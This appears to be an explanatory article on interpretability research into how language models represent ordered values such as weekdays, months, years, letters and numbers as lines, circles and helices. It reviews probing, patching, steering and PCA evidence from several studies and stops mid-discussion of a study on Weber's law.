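# How neural networks lay out numbers and ordered sequences in their embeddings

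## What does it mean for values to have positions inside a neural network?

A neural network represents everything it processes, whether a word, a number or a month, as a list of numbers called a vector. A vector with two entries marks a point on a page, and one with three marks a point in a room. A vector with thousands of entries also marks a point, though in a space nobody can picture. Each month or number therefore has a position inside the network, and a researcher can ask whether January lies near February, whether the numbers from 1 to 100 run in order, and what curve they follow if they do. Researchers have found lines, circles and helices this way. They mostly study language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of these use a design called the transformer.

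### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. "January" is usually one token, while a long number often becomes several. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The entries start out random, and training adjusts them gradually to improve the model's predictions, without anyone specifying that March follows February. Researchers also use "embedding" for the vector of an item, such as a month or a person, when they treat that vector as a point in space.

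The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). At each token position the model keeps a running vector, which begins as the embedding and to which every layer adds its own output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If a(k) and m(k) stand for what the two parts of layer k add, the vector after layer ℓ is

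h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different subspaces can hold different information. A subspace is a small set of directions inside the full space, such as a plane. The model converts the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token.

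Attention, the first part of each layer, moves information between positions. It has several heads, each of which assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current position's residual stream. In "Three months after January is", a head can carry information about January to the last position, where the model produces the answer. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

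The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position in the sequence separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ (for instance one that turns negative values into zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix: W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The intermediate vector typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream. The nonlinear function lets the MLP bend a layout, whereas a matrix alone could only rotate, stretch or flatten it.

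### Distance, direction and order

The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so they are the natural place to look for meaning.

The idea that directions carry meaning came first. In early word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. This well-known pattern doesn't always hold. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of analogies like this in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

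The distance between two values' positions can represent how similar the values are. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from cognitive science, where human mistakes give it some support. People who get the current day wrong, for example, most often name a neighbouring day. Which values count as neighbours depends on the kind of order they have. Numbers have magnitude, so the gap from 4 to 8 equals the gap from 8 to 12, and 8 is twice 4. The alphabet has only a total order, which runs from a first item to a last one, so D comes after B but is not twice B. The months have a cyclic order, which returns to its start. The same items can have more than one kind of order. Months also run from first to last within a year, and the last digits of whole numbers repeat in a cycle as the numbers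 grow.

If the months lie on a line, with January at 1, July at 7 and December at 12, then December and January are 11 units apart, while January and July are 6 apart. The line puts two adjacent months almost twice as far from each other as two months separated by half a year.

The months can also lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The straight-line distance between two months k steps apart is then 2r sin(15° × k), where r is the radius. A radius of 1.93 makes neighbouring months 1 unit apart, as they were on the line.

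| Pair | Steps in the calendar | Distance on the line | Distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December to January | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| January to July | 6 | 6 | 3.86 |

No spacing along a line can put every month one unit from both of its calendar neighbours while keeping all the months at separate points. The leftmost month's two neighbours must both lie to its right, so if both are one unit away, they occupy the same point.

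The usual way to write down a position on such a circle is a Fourier feature, a pair of coordinates that repeats every T steps:

F(n) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The months are the case T = 12. For n = 7 and T = 10, the angle is 7/10 of a full turn, or 252 degrees, and the feature is (−0.31, −0.95). The numbers 17 and 27 land on the same point, so a circle with T = 10 records a number's last digit but not its size. Adding 3 to any number turns its point by 108 degrees. A layout can represent both size and remainder by combining a straight direction with one or more circles, which gives a helix, the shape some researchers report for numbers in language models.

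### What principal components show and hide

We can't visualize a thousand dimensions, so nearly every picture of these shapes relies on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two or three of these directions, called principal components, gives a low-dimensional projection of them. If the twelve months lie on a perfect circle, the projection loses nothing, because two components capture all the variation.

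Real activations contain much else, and the largest variation need not be the interesting part. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) analysed a circle of weekdays that lay in the second and third components, so a plot of the first two would have shown it edge-on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most alternatives, both at detecting concepts and at finding directions that control a model's output. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against dismissing the remaining components as noise when a shape looks clean in the first few, because they may be what keeps the points at the right distances from each other.

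PCA can also produce shapes that mean very little. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a 2025 paper on how small transformers change during training, cites a known result that the principal components of a random walk, a path in which every step is pure chance, are waves. In a long random walk, the first component follows half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Since cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which seems to have a turning point in the middle. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks that learned nuclear physics data, describes two signs of these phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves account for more of the variation. Real circles can mislead as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025)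 shows that if a network holds two circles with different periods and the plot takes one component from each, the result is a looping Lissajous curve. A tidy curve in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence until further tests have been run.

### Three tools: probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple model that tests what a researcher can read out of an activation h. It is usually linear, with the form ŷ = Wh + b, and the researcher fits W and b on examples where the right answer y is known. The result depends heavily on which quantity the researcher tries to predict. Suppose a network stores the months on a perfect circle and a researcher fits a linear probe for the month's number, 1 to 12. The best possible probe captures about 63% of the variance, and it predicts 5.5 for January and 7.5 for December. That score might suggest that the months lie roughly along a line, but a linear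 probe for the two circle coordinates would be exact. The choice also mattered for a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have picked up something correlated with its target. One safeguard is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels reveals little about the network.

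Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular activation. Take the prompts "Two months after January is" and "Two months after May is". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position, then runs the first prompt and substitutes the saved activation at the same place. If the answer changes from March to July, the output depends on what that activation contains. The usual measure is M(original) − M(patched), where M might be the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Researchers can also replace only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace, such as the plane of a circle, to test it separately from everything else at that position.

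A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route. Barez and colleagues give this warning about a related method, which erases information instead of swapping it, but it applies here too.

Researchers use steering to test what happens when a point moves. They usually add a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to an activation h, giving h + αv. Often v is the average activation for one kind of input minus the average for another. This moves the activation in a straight line. If the months lie on a circle, the line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. Researchers can instead move the activation along the curve, through February, March and so on. Wurgaft and colleagues call this manifold steering, a manifold being the smooth curve or surface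 on which a family of activations lies.

When steering an activation changes the output as intended, it shows that the activation influences the output, which a probe cannot do. But it does not explain how the network computes that output. Barez and colleagues note that one intervention may alter several features at once, or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

### The view that concepts are single directions

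Most of these methods developed around the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents each concept as one direction and that the distance along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with one direction φ for each concept. Lee and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper by Pitz and others, who used it for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. In machine learning, the phrase spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and others, and 447 papers used it in 2025.

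The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are single directions, and the weak version is that some are. Curved layouts count against the strong version but not the weak one. Lee and colleagues complain that hardly anything could count against the weak version, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. They would prefer that researchers make claims about one feature, at one place in one model, on stated data.

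A circle is a counterexample even though it consists of two directions, a cosine and a sine, because it is what Engels and colleagues call an irreducible feature. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a pair that does split, unlike the two coordinates of a circle. In the example with T = 10, a first coordinate of −0.31 limits the second to 0.95 or −0.95, so the digit is 3 or 7.

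How much this changes depends on what "linear" means. Olah separates two claims that the original wording combined. One is that features are one-dimensional, and the other is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks the second claim is the one that matters, and a circle can satisfy it, because the network can add a point in the circle's plane to whatever else is in the residual stream and can scale it up or down. Engels and colleagues agree, and direct their evidence only against the one-dimensional claim. On this reading, each month still has its own direction, from the centre of the circle outwards, and a probe or a steering vector for July alone works as before. But a single direction cannot represent that July lies between June and August, or that December leads back to January.

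## What shapes do days, months, letters and other ordered lists take?

### How the weekday and month circles came to light

Engels and colleagues found their weekday and month circles while searching for irreducible features, which no rotation or shift can split. Real activations rarely split perfectly, so they use two scores to measure how close a feature comes to splitting. For points in a plane, the separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other) over 1,000 angles of rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around any one straight line. It is high when the feature is really several features that are never active together, as would happen if each dog breed had its own direction. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and, despite the name, a high separability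 index.

The candidates came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation x from as few of them as possible. It minimises ‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² plus a penalty on the number of directions in use. The columns of D are the directions, E computes how much of each to use, and ReLU turns negative amounts into zero. When activations lie on a circle, a large dictionary tends to spread many directions around it, each active only for nearby points. Two directions could be enough to rebuild the circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which would increase the penalty. Neighbouring directions around the circle differ by small angles, so an algorithm that groups directions by angle should put all of the circle's directions in one cluster.

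Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of them by eye. One cluster held the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. In the larger Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found circles of weekdays and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The largest principal component usually measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is more like a cone than a flat ring.

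The two scores support what the researchers saw, but the scores alone would not have been enough to identify the circles. Among GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues couldn't tell why they found so few interpretable shapes, but the clustering may be one reason. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that similarity between directions is not always enough to find a curve. They instead grouped directions that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and recovered both known curves and new ones.

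### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Pairing seven days with seven durations gives 49 prompts, and the same design for months gives 144. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly. In 17 of its 19 wrong answers about months, Mistral gave the month just before the right one. Both models failed when the same kind of problem appeared as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

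GPT-2 got 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right. Random guessing among the days or months would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the tasks even though it represents days and months in circles.

In the two models that could do the task, the researchers intervened directly on the circle. They fitted a linear probe from the five largest principal components at the day's token to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. They then replaced one day's point with another's, such as Monday's with Friday's, and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle to represent the day, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. They repeated this for every prompt and every other day or month, for a total of 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions at each layer.

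In the early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation, especially for weekdays. Changing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final position.

The plane that the sparse autoencoder found also worked. The measure is the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative number means that the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01 on average and a probe fitted directly to that layer gave −2.58. When the researchers applied both at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted probe only 0.03. The autoencoder's plane, which came from a general search, was therefore more robust, so the circle is less likely to be a product of the fitting.

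Engels and colleagues also placed points inside and outside the circle, at up to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the point slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees between days that are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and conclude that the ring behaves more like seven separate states.

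These interventions show that the models' computation can get the day from its position on the circle, but they don't show that the models add by rotating around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which a model represents a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute.

### Open curves for years, letters and ages

In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along an open, winding curve, although they looked circular in two-dimensional plots. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) revealed the curve by plotting the same activations in three dimensions. To test the order, the researchers linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and ranked the points by their distance from 1900 along these links. The ranking almost matched the calendar, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Only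 the starting point came from the true dates, so this is good evidence that the order is in the activations and not just in how researchers read the plots.

Letters also lie on an open curve, at least when a model is about to name one. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What letter comes four letters after M?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. Ages also formed an open curve, in questions like "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?", whereas weekdays and months formed closed loops in the same model and layer.

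The model's output probabilities had a matching layout, because the model gave most of the probability to one answer and much of the rest to its neighbours. For letters, distance along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.71 for straight-line distance between activations. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. The lower correlations show how strongly the layouts bend. The 0.999 correlations are weaker evidence of a match than they seem, since both curves run through the items in their known order, and longer stretches of one will tend to match longer stretches of the other. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so these results provide little evidence about how the model represents a letter when it first reads it.

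### Dates and places along straight directions

Before the work on circles, the leading example of an ordered layout was a straight line. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected about 20,000 to 40,000 names for each of six datasets. Three covered places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name through Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to the activation at its last token to predict latitude and longitude or the date.

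On names that the probes had not seen, those for the largest model, Llama-2-70b, explained this share of the variance (R²):

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

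The nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, hardly improved on the linear ones. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and putting ten random tokens before a name made the results clearly worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the geography in their map could have come from the probe rather than the model. Even if the model had only a separate direction for each country, with no information about where the countries lie, a probe could learn to multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. So they left out whole countries, states, centuries or decades when fitting the probe. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other names whose predicted positions lay closer to the true one, which is 0.5 by chance. Leaving out a place's country raised the error for world places from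 0.071 to 0.164, while the error for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. The evidence for a continuous layout is therefore stronger for dates than for places.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, so the researchers also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they fixed its value in prompts that ended "was written in 19", the model's predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book.

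### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

The items so far are mostly words or names with a fixed place in an order, but Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied quantities that a model often has to work out from the surrounding text. They followed up on the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curve. They tested four ordinal quantities, counting table row and table column separately, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each value they averaged the activations, then counted how many principal components captured 90% of the variance among the averages.

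| Quantity | Values | Best linear probe, across models | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 98–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Python indentation | 0 to 5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude (power of ten) | 0 to 8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar classify bracket depth and table column as clean one-dimensional curves. Indentation and table row took up more dimensions in the Gemma models, but in Qwen3-4B both collapsed to one dimension in the middle layers. Magnitude could be partly decoded with a probe but formed no clear sequence. In the Gemma models, they used sparse autoencoders to find directions that responded selectively to certain magnitudes, but none of the top 20 rose or fell steadily with size at any layer they examined.

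They explain this by local computability. When the token itself largely determines the value, they argue, the embedding layer can already put it in the right position on a simple curve. When the model has to combine information from several positions, as for indentation and table rows, attention heads build the layout, and it takes more dimensions. In their view, magnitude has a more diffuse layout because it requires the model to extract meaning.

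Measurements of the attention heads provide some support for this. Bassi and Tomar measured how much each head rearranges the distances between values when it computes its query, the vector that helps determine which positions the head attends to. A score of 0 means that the distances keep their pattern. For brackets the highest score was 0.13, so the heads barely changed the layout. For indentation the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and the values stayed largely in order. Qwen3-4B also strongly rearranged the distances between magnitudes (0.72), but the magnitudes lost their order.

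Bracket depth is weak evidence for this account, however. An opening bracket can occur at any depth, so the character alone can't determine the value. The probe was right on at least 99% of its training examples but only 53 to 57% of new ones, and Bassi and Tomar suspect that it memorised links between particular tokens and depths. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction. A single dominant component would also appear if one point were far from a tight cluster of the others. The layout may therefore mostly separate "outside brackets" from "inside brackets", although a few autoencoder directions did rise with depth. Table columns are a better example of a one-dimensional layout.

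In the patching experiment on Gemma-2-2B, replacing the three main directions with those from a token of another value cut the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing three random directions barely changed it. This shows where the information lies, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because Bassi and Tomar tested only the probe, not whether the model then wrote different text.

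### Where the layouts agree and differ

In most of these layouts, items that are next to each other in the list are also close together in the representation space. Bhalla and colleagues also found this for ages, temperatures, days and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Numeric magnitude is the main exception, and the deeper bracket levels are hard to tell apart.

A layout usually forms a closed loop if the list repeats and an open curve if it doesn't. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found a closed loop for months and an open curve for historical years. They trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other in text. Both shapes also have ripples, which are smaller, faster waves that appear in the later principal components. Modell and colleagues showed that the weekday and month circles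 in Mistral also weave up and down through a third dimension, so "circle" describes the order of the points better than their exact positions.

The ripples also explain how Gurnee and Tegmark could read dates along a straight direction even if years lie on a curve. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can add up the waves to approximate a straight line, with an error that shrinks as it uses more components, so a successful linear probe doesn't imply that the layout is straight.

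The shape also depends on the layer. The weekday and month circles are visible at many layers of Mistral and Llama, but not all. One reason a layout can change with depth is that some words, such as "May", are ambiguous on their own. When the context makes clear that "May" means the month, the months become more circular from layer to layer. The shape can also depend on the question. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared lines, circles, semicircles and clusters by how well each predicted the distances between activations for held-out examples. Dates, times of day and durations took similar shapes across model families, but the shape changed when the same facts came before a different question. Rival shapes often had close scores, so choosing between them required statistical tests.

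It is less clear whether different lists share the same directions. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that turn an item into the next one, found that position in a list could transfer between numbers, months and days, as if they shared a subspace. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) found nearly perpendicular directions for digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The months fit a line worst. The two results can both be right, because Singh fitted a separate probe to each short list, and with about a dozen points in more than a thousand dimensions, many different directions fit the order equally well.

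## Are numbers laid out on a line, a curve or a set of circles?

Numbers are ordered both by size and by the cycle of their last digits. Researchers have described the layout of numbers in language models as a straight line, a line on which large numbers crowd together, one circle for each decimal digit, or a helix. These descriptions come from different methods and number ranges, and they conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

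### Size along a line

The evidence for a straight line comes from linear probes. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave 9,000 addition questions, with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral 7B. They then fitted a probe to the activation at each number's last digit. The target was log₂(x) rather than the number x, because the numbers differed by a factor of up to a billion and an ordinary regression could have been badly inaccurate. So the line they found is straight in the logarithm of the number, and going from 100 to 200 covers the same distance on it as going from one million to two million.

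The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and small neural networks worked no better as probes. The probes did worse at predicting a random number with the same number of digits, so they had learned more than each number's length. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true number. Predictions can correlate almost perfectly with the true values and still miss by more than 1%, because the numbers cover a wide range. A probe that explained 99.9% of the variance in these logarithms would still have a typical error of about 20% of the number.

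Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction, towards larger numbers, while it answered four-digit addition questions. With the best choice of layers, the answer grew in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, it rose from 6455 to 12515. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the result shows that the direction influences the answer's size, but not that the model reads exact values from it.

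A probe that predicts logarithms can't show how far apart a model places numbers. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured this spacing in six models, using prompts that repeat numbers, such as "17=17, 940=940, 8=8, 105=". They chose numbers in groups around successive powers of ten and averaged each group's position on the first principal component. They then fitted β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows from one pair to the next. If numbers were evenly spaced, each gap would be ten times the one before, so β would be 10. On a logarithmic line, all the gaps would be equal and β would be 1. A value below 1 means the compression is stronger than logarithmic.

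| Model | Rank correlation with size (PCA) | β (PCA) | β (supervised projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with higher values as closer to even spacing, but 1.33 is still far below 10. The PCA result for Llama 3.1 8B means little, because the first component barely puts the numbers in order. The last column comes from partial least squares, which finds the direction that best tracks the numbers' values. This method favours directions along which large numbers spread out, and it gave less compression for every model, so the measured compression depends partly on the direction chosen. The estimate for Mistral is very uncertain, with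 a standard deviation of 8.28.

Some of this pattern may also come from the length of the numbers, because the number of digits in a number grows roughly with its logarithm. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of similar lengths. The first component explained much less of the variance for letters, but in Pythia and Mistral it still put the strings largely in order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and compressed the longer ones.

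### One circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that when Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model held 833 as a position on a line and read that position slightly wrong, it would answer 831 or 834 instead. The paper also tested whether the model could pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. On a line, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect.

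Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the activations. For each digit, they fitted a probe to predict its Fourier feature with period 10, which places the ten possible values around a circle. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 to fit the probes and 200 others to test them. From layer 3 onwards, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When the numbers were written in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, although it was higher for base 5. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Digit circles are not very surprising in Mistral, which splits numbers into digits before processing them, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999 and could have represented these numbers without separating their digits.

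Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and turning one digit's point halfway round its circle at layer 3. For the tens digit, this should change 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens and 15% for the hundreds and units, and came close in about half. These rates are low, but a similar intervention along a straight direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number, or that some information had already moved to later positions.

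An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that models use individual digits, although the title of their paper implies otherwise. They ran Mistral on 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at one digit with the activation from a run where the first number was 9999. When they did this at the last digit, a probe could read the whole value 9999 from the new activation, but the model answered 6913, as if only the 8 had become a 9. It would have answered 11233 if it had used the whole value. Replacing the activation at the 6 gave 7212, the right answer for 5978 + 1234.

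### A helix for size and remainders

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for both kinds of order together. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on whole numbers up to 360 and examined the activations after its first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose in nearly a straight line. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, the divisors of ten. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

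h(a) ≈ C · B(a),

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The first entry records size, and each pair after it is a Fourier feature. The matrix C, fitted by regression, gives each entry a direction and a length in the model's activation space. A single period would produce an ordinary helix, like a spring, but with four periods the point goes around four circles at different speeds as it moves along the line.

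On the circle with period 10, the number 37 lies at 252 degrees, the same point as 7. On the circle with period 100, it lies at 133.2 degrees, which is 0.37 of a turn. The table compares 37 with two other numbers.

| Number | Position on the line | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 133.2° | 252° | 144° | 180° |
| 38 | 38 | 136.8° | 288° | 216° | 0° |
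| 47 | 47 | 169.2° | 252° | 144° | 180° |

The numbers 37 and 47 share a last digit, so they coincide on the three short-period circles. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle and 10 apart on the line. The numbers 37 and 38 are close together on the line and the period-100 circle, but on opposite sides of the period-2 circle because one is odd and the other even. A later layer can get the last digit from the short-period circles and the approximate size from the line or the period-100 circle. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods tend to have larger radii, so they contribute more to the overall distance between two numbers.

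The small circles help with precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997). They then simulated addition by adding two numbers' positions on the line and taking the number nearest the result. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An error of only 1% of the line's range is enough to turn 37 into 38, but the two numbers are a tenth of a turn apart on the period-10 circle.

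Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to measure how much of the useful information the helix captures. They ran a prompt with a first number other than a, replaced that number's activation with the fitted point for a, and measured how much the score of the right answer to a + b rose. The figures are averages over 100 pairs of prompts in GPT-J, at the best layer for each method.

| What they put in place of the activation | Rise in the right answer's score |
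|---|---|
| The full activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix with all four periods | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a, up to the ninth power | 3.09 |

The helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the full activation, and the circles alone recover 82%. The line adds little here because each number from 0 to 99 already has its own position on the period-100 circle. The helix also outperformed the principal components on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the effect disappeared, so the formula can't fit arbitrary arrangements. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

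In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the helix and the circles again beat the other approximations at most numbers of parameters. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add by rotating these circles, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The helix does less well on tasks other than addition and subtraction. It scored 4.55 on dividing by 5 and rounding down, against 5.24 for the principal components, and 5.16 against 6.65 on multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J's activations therefore contain information about numbers that the formula leaves out. The choice of periods also involved some judgement. The wave with period 2 appeared in an analysis of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, though the patching results support it. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10.

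### How the descriptions fit together

The digit circles and the helix are hard to tell apart. A circle for the tens digit would put every number from 30 to 39 at 108 degrees, while the helix's period-100 circle spreads them from 108 to 140.4 degrees. A linear probe for the tens digit can rotate the whole period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, which leaves every number within 16.2 degrees of its digit's position. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so without noise, rounding to the nearest one would always give the right digit. Levy and Geva's intervention doesn't separate the two layouts either, because changing 75 to 25 is half a turn on both circles. One could separate them by checking whether the probe's mistakes cluster at numbers on either side of a change in the tens digit, such as 39 and 40.

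The line and the circles can coexist because different methods pick up different parts of an activation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) makes a related argument about the straight and compressed lines. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and averaged the activations for each number. At every layer, Cacioli compared the 325 pairwise distances between these averages with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms.

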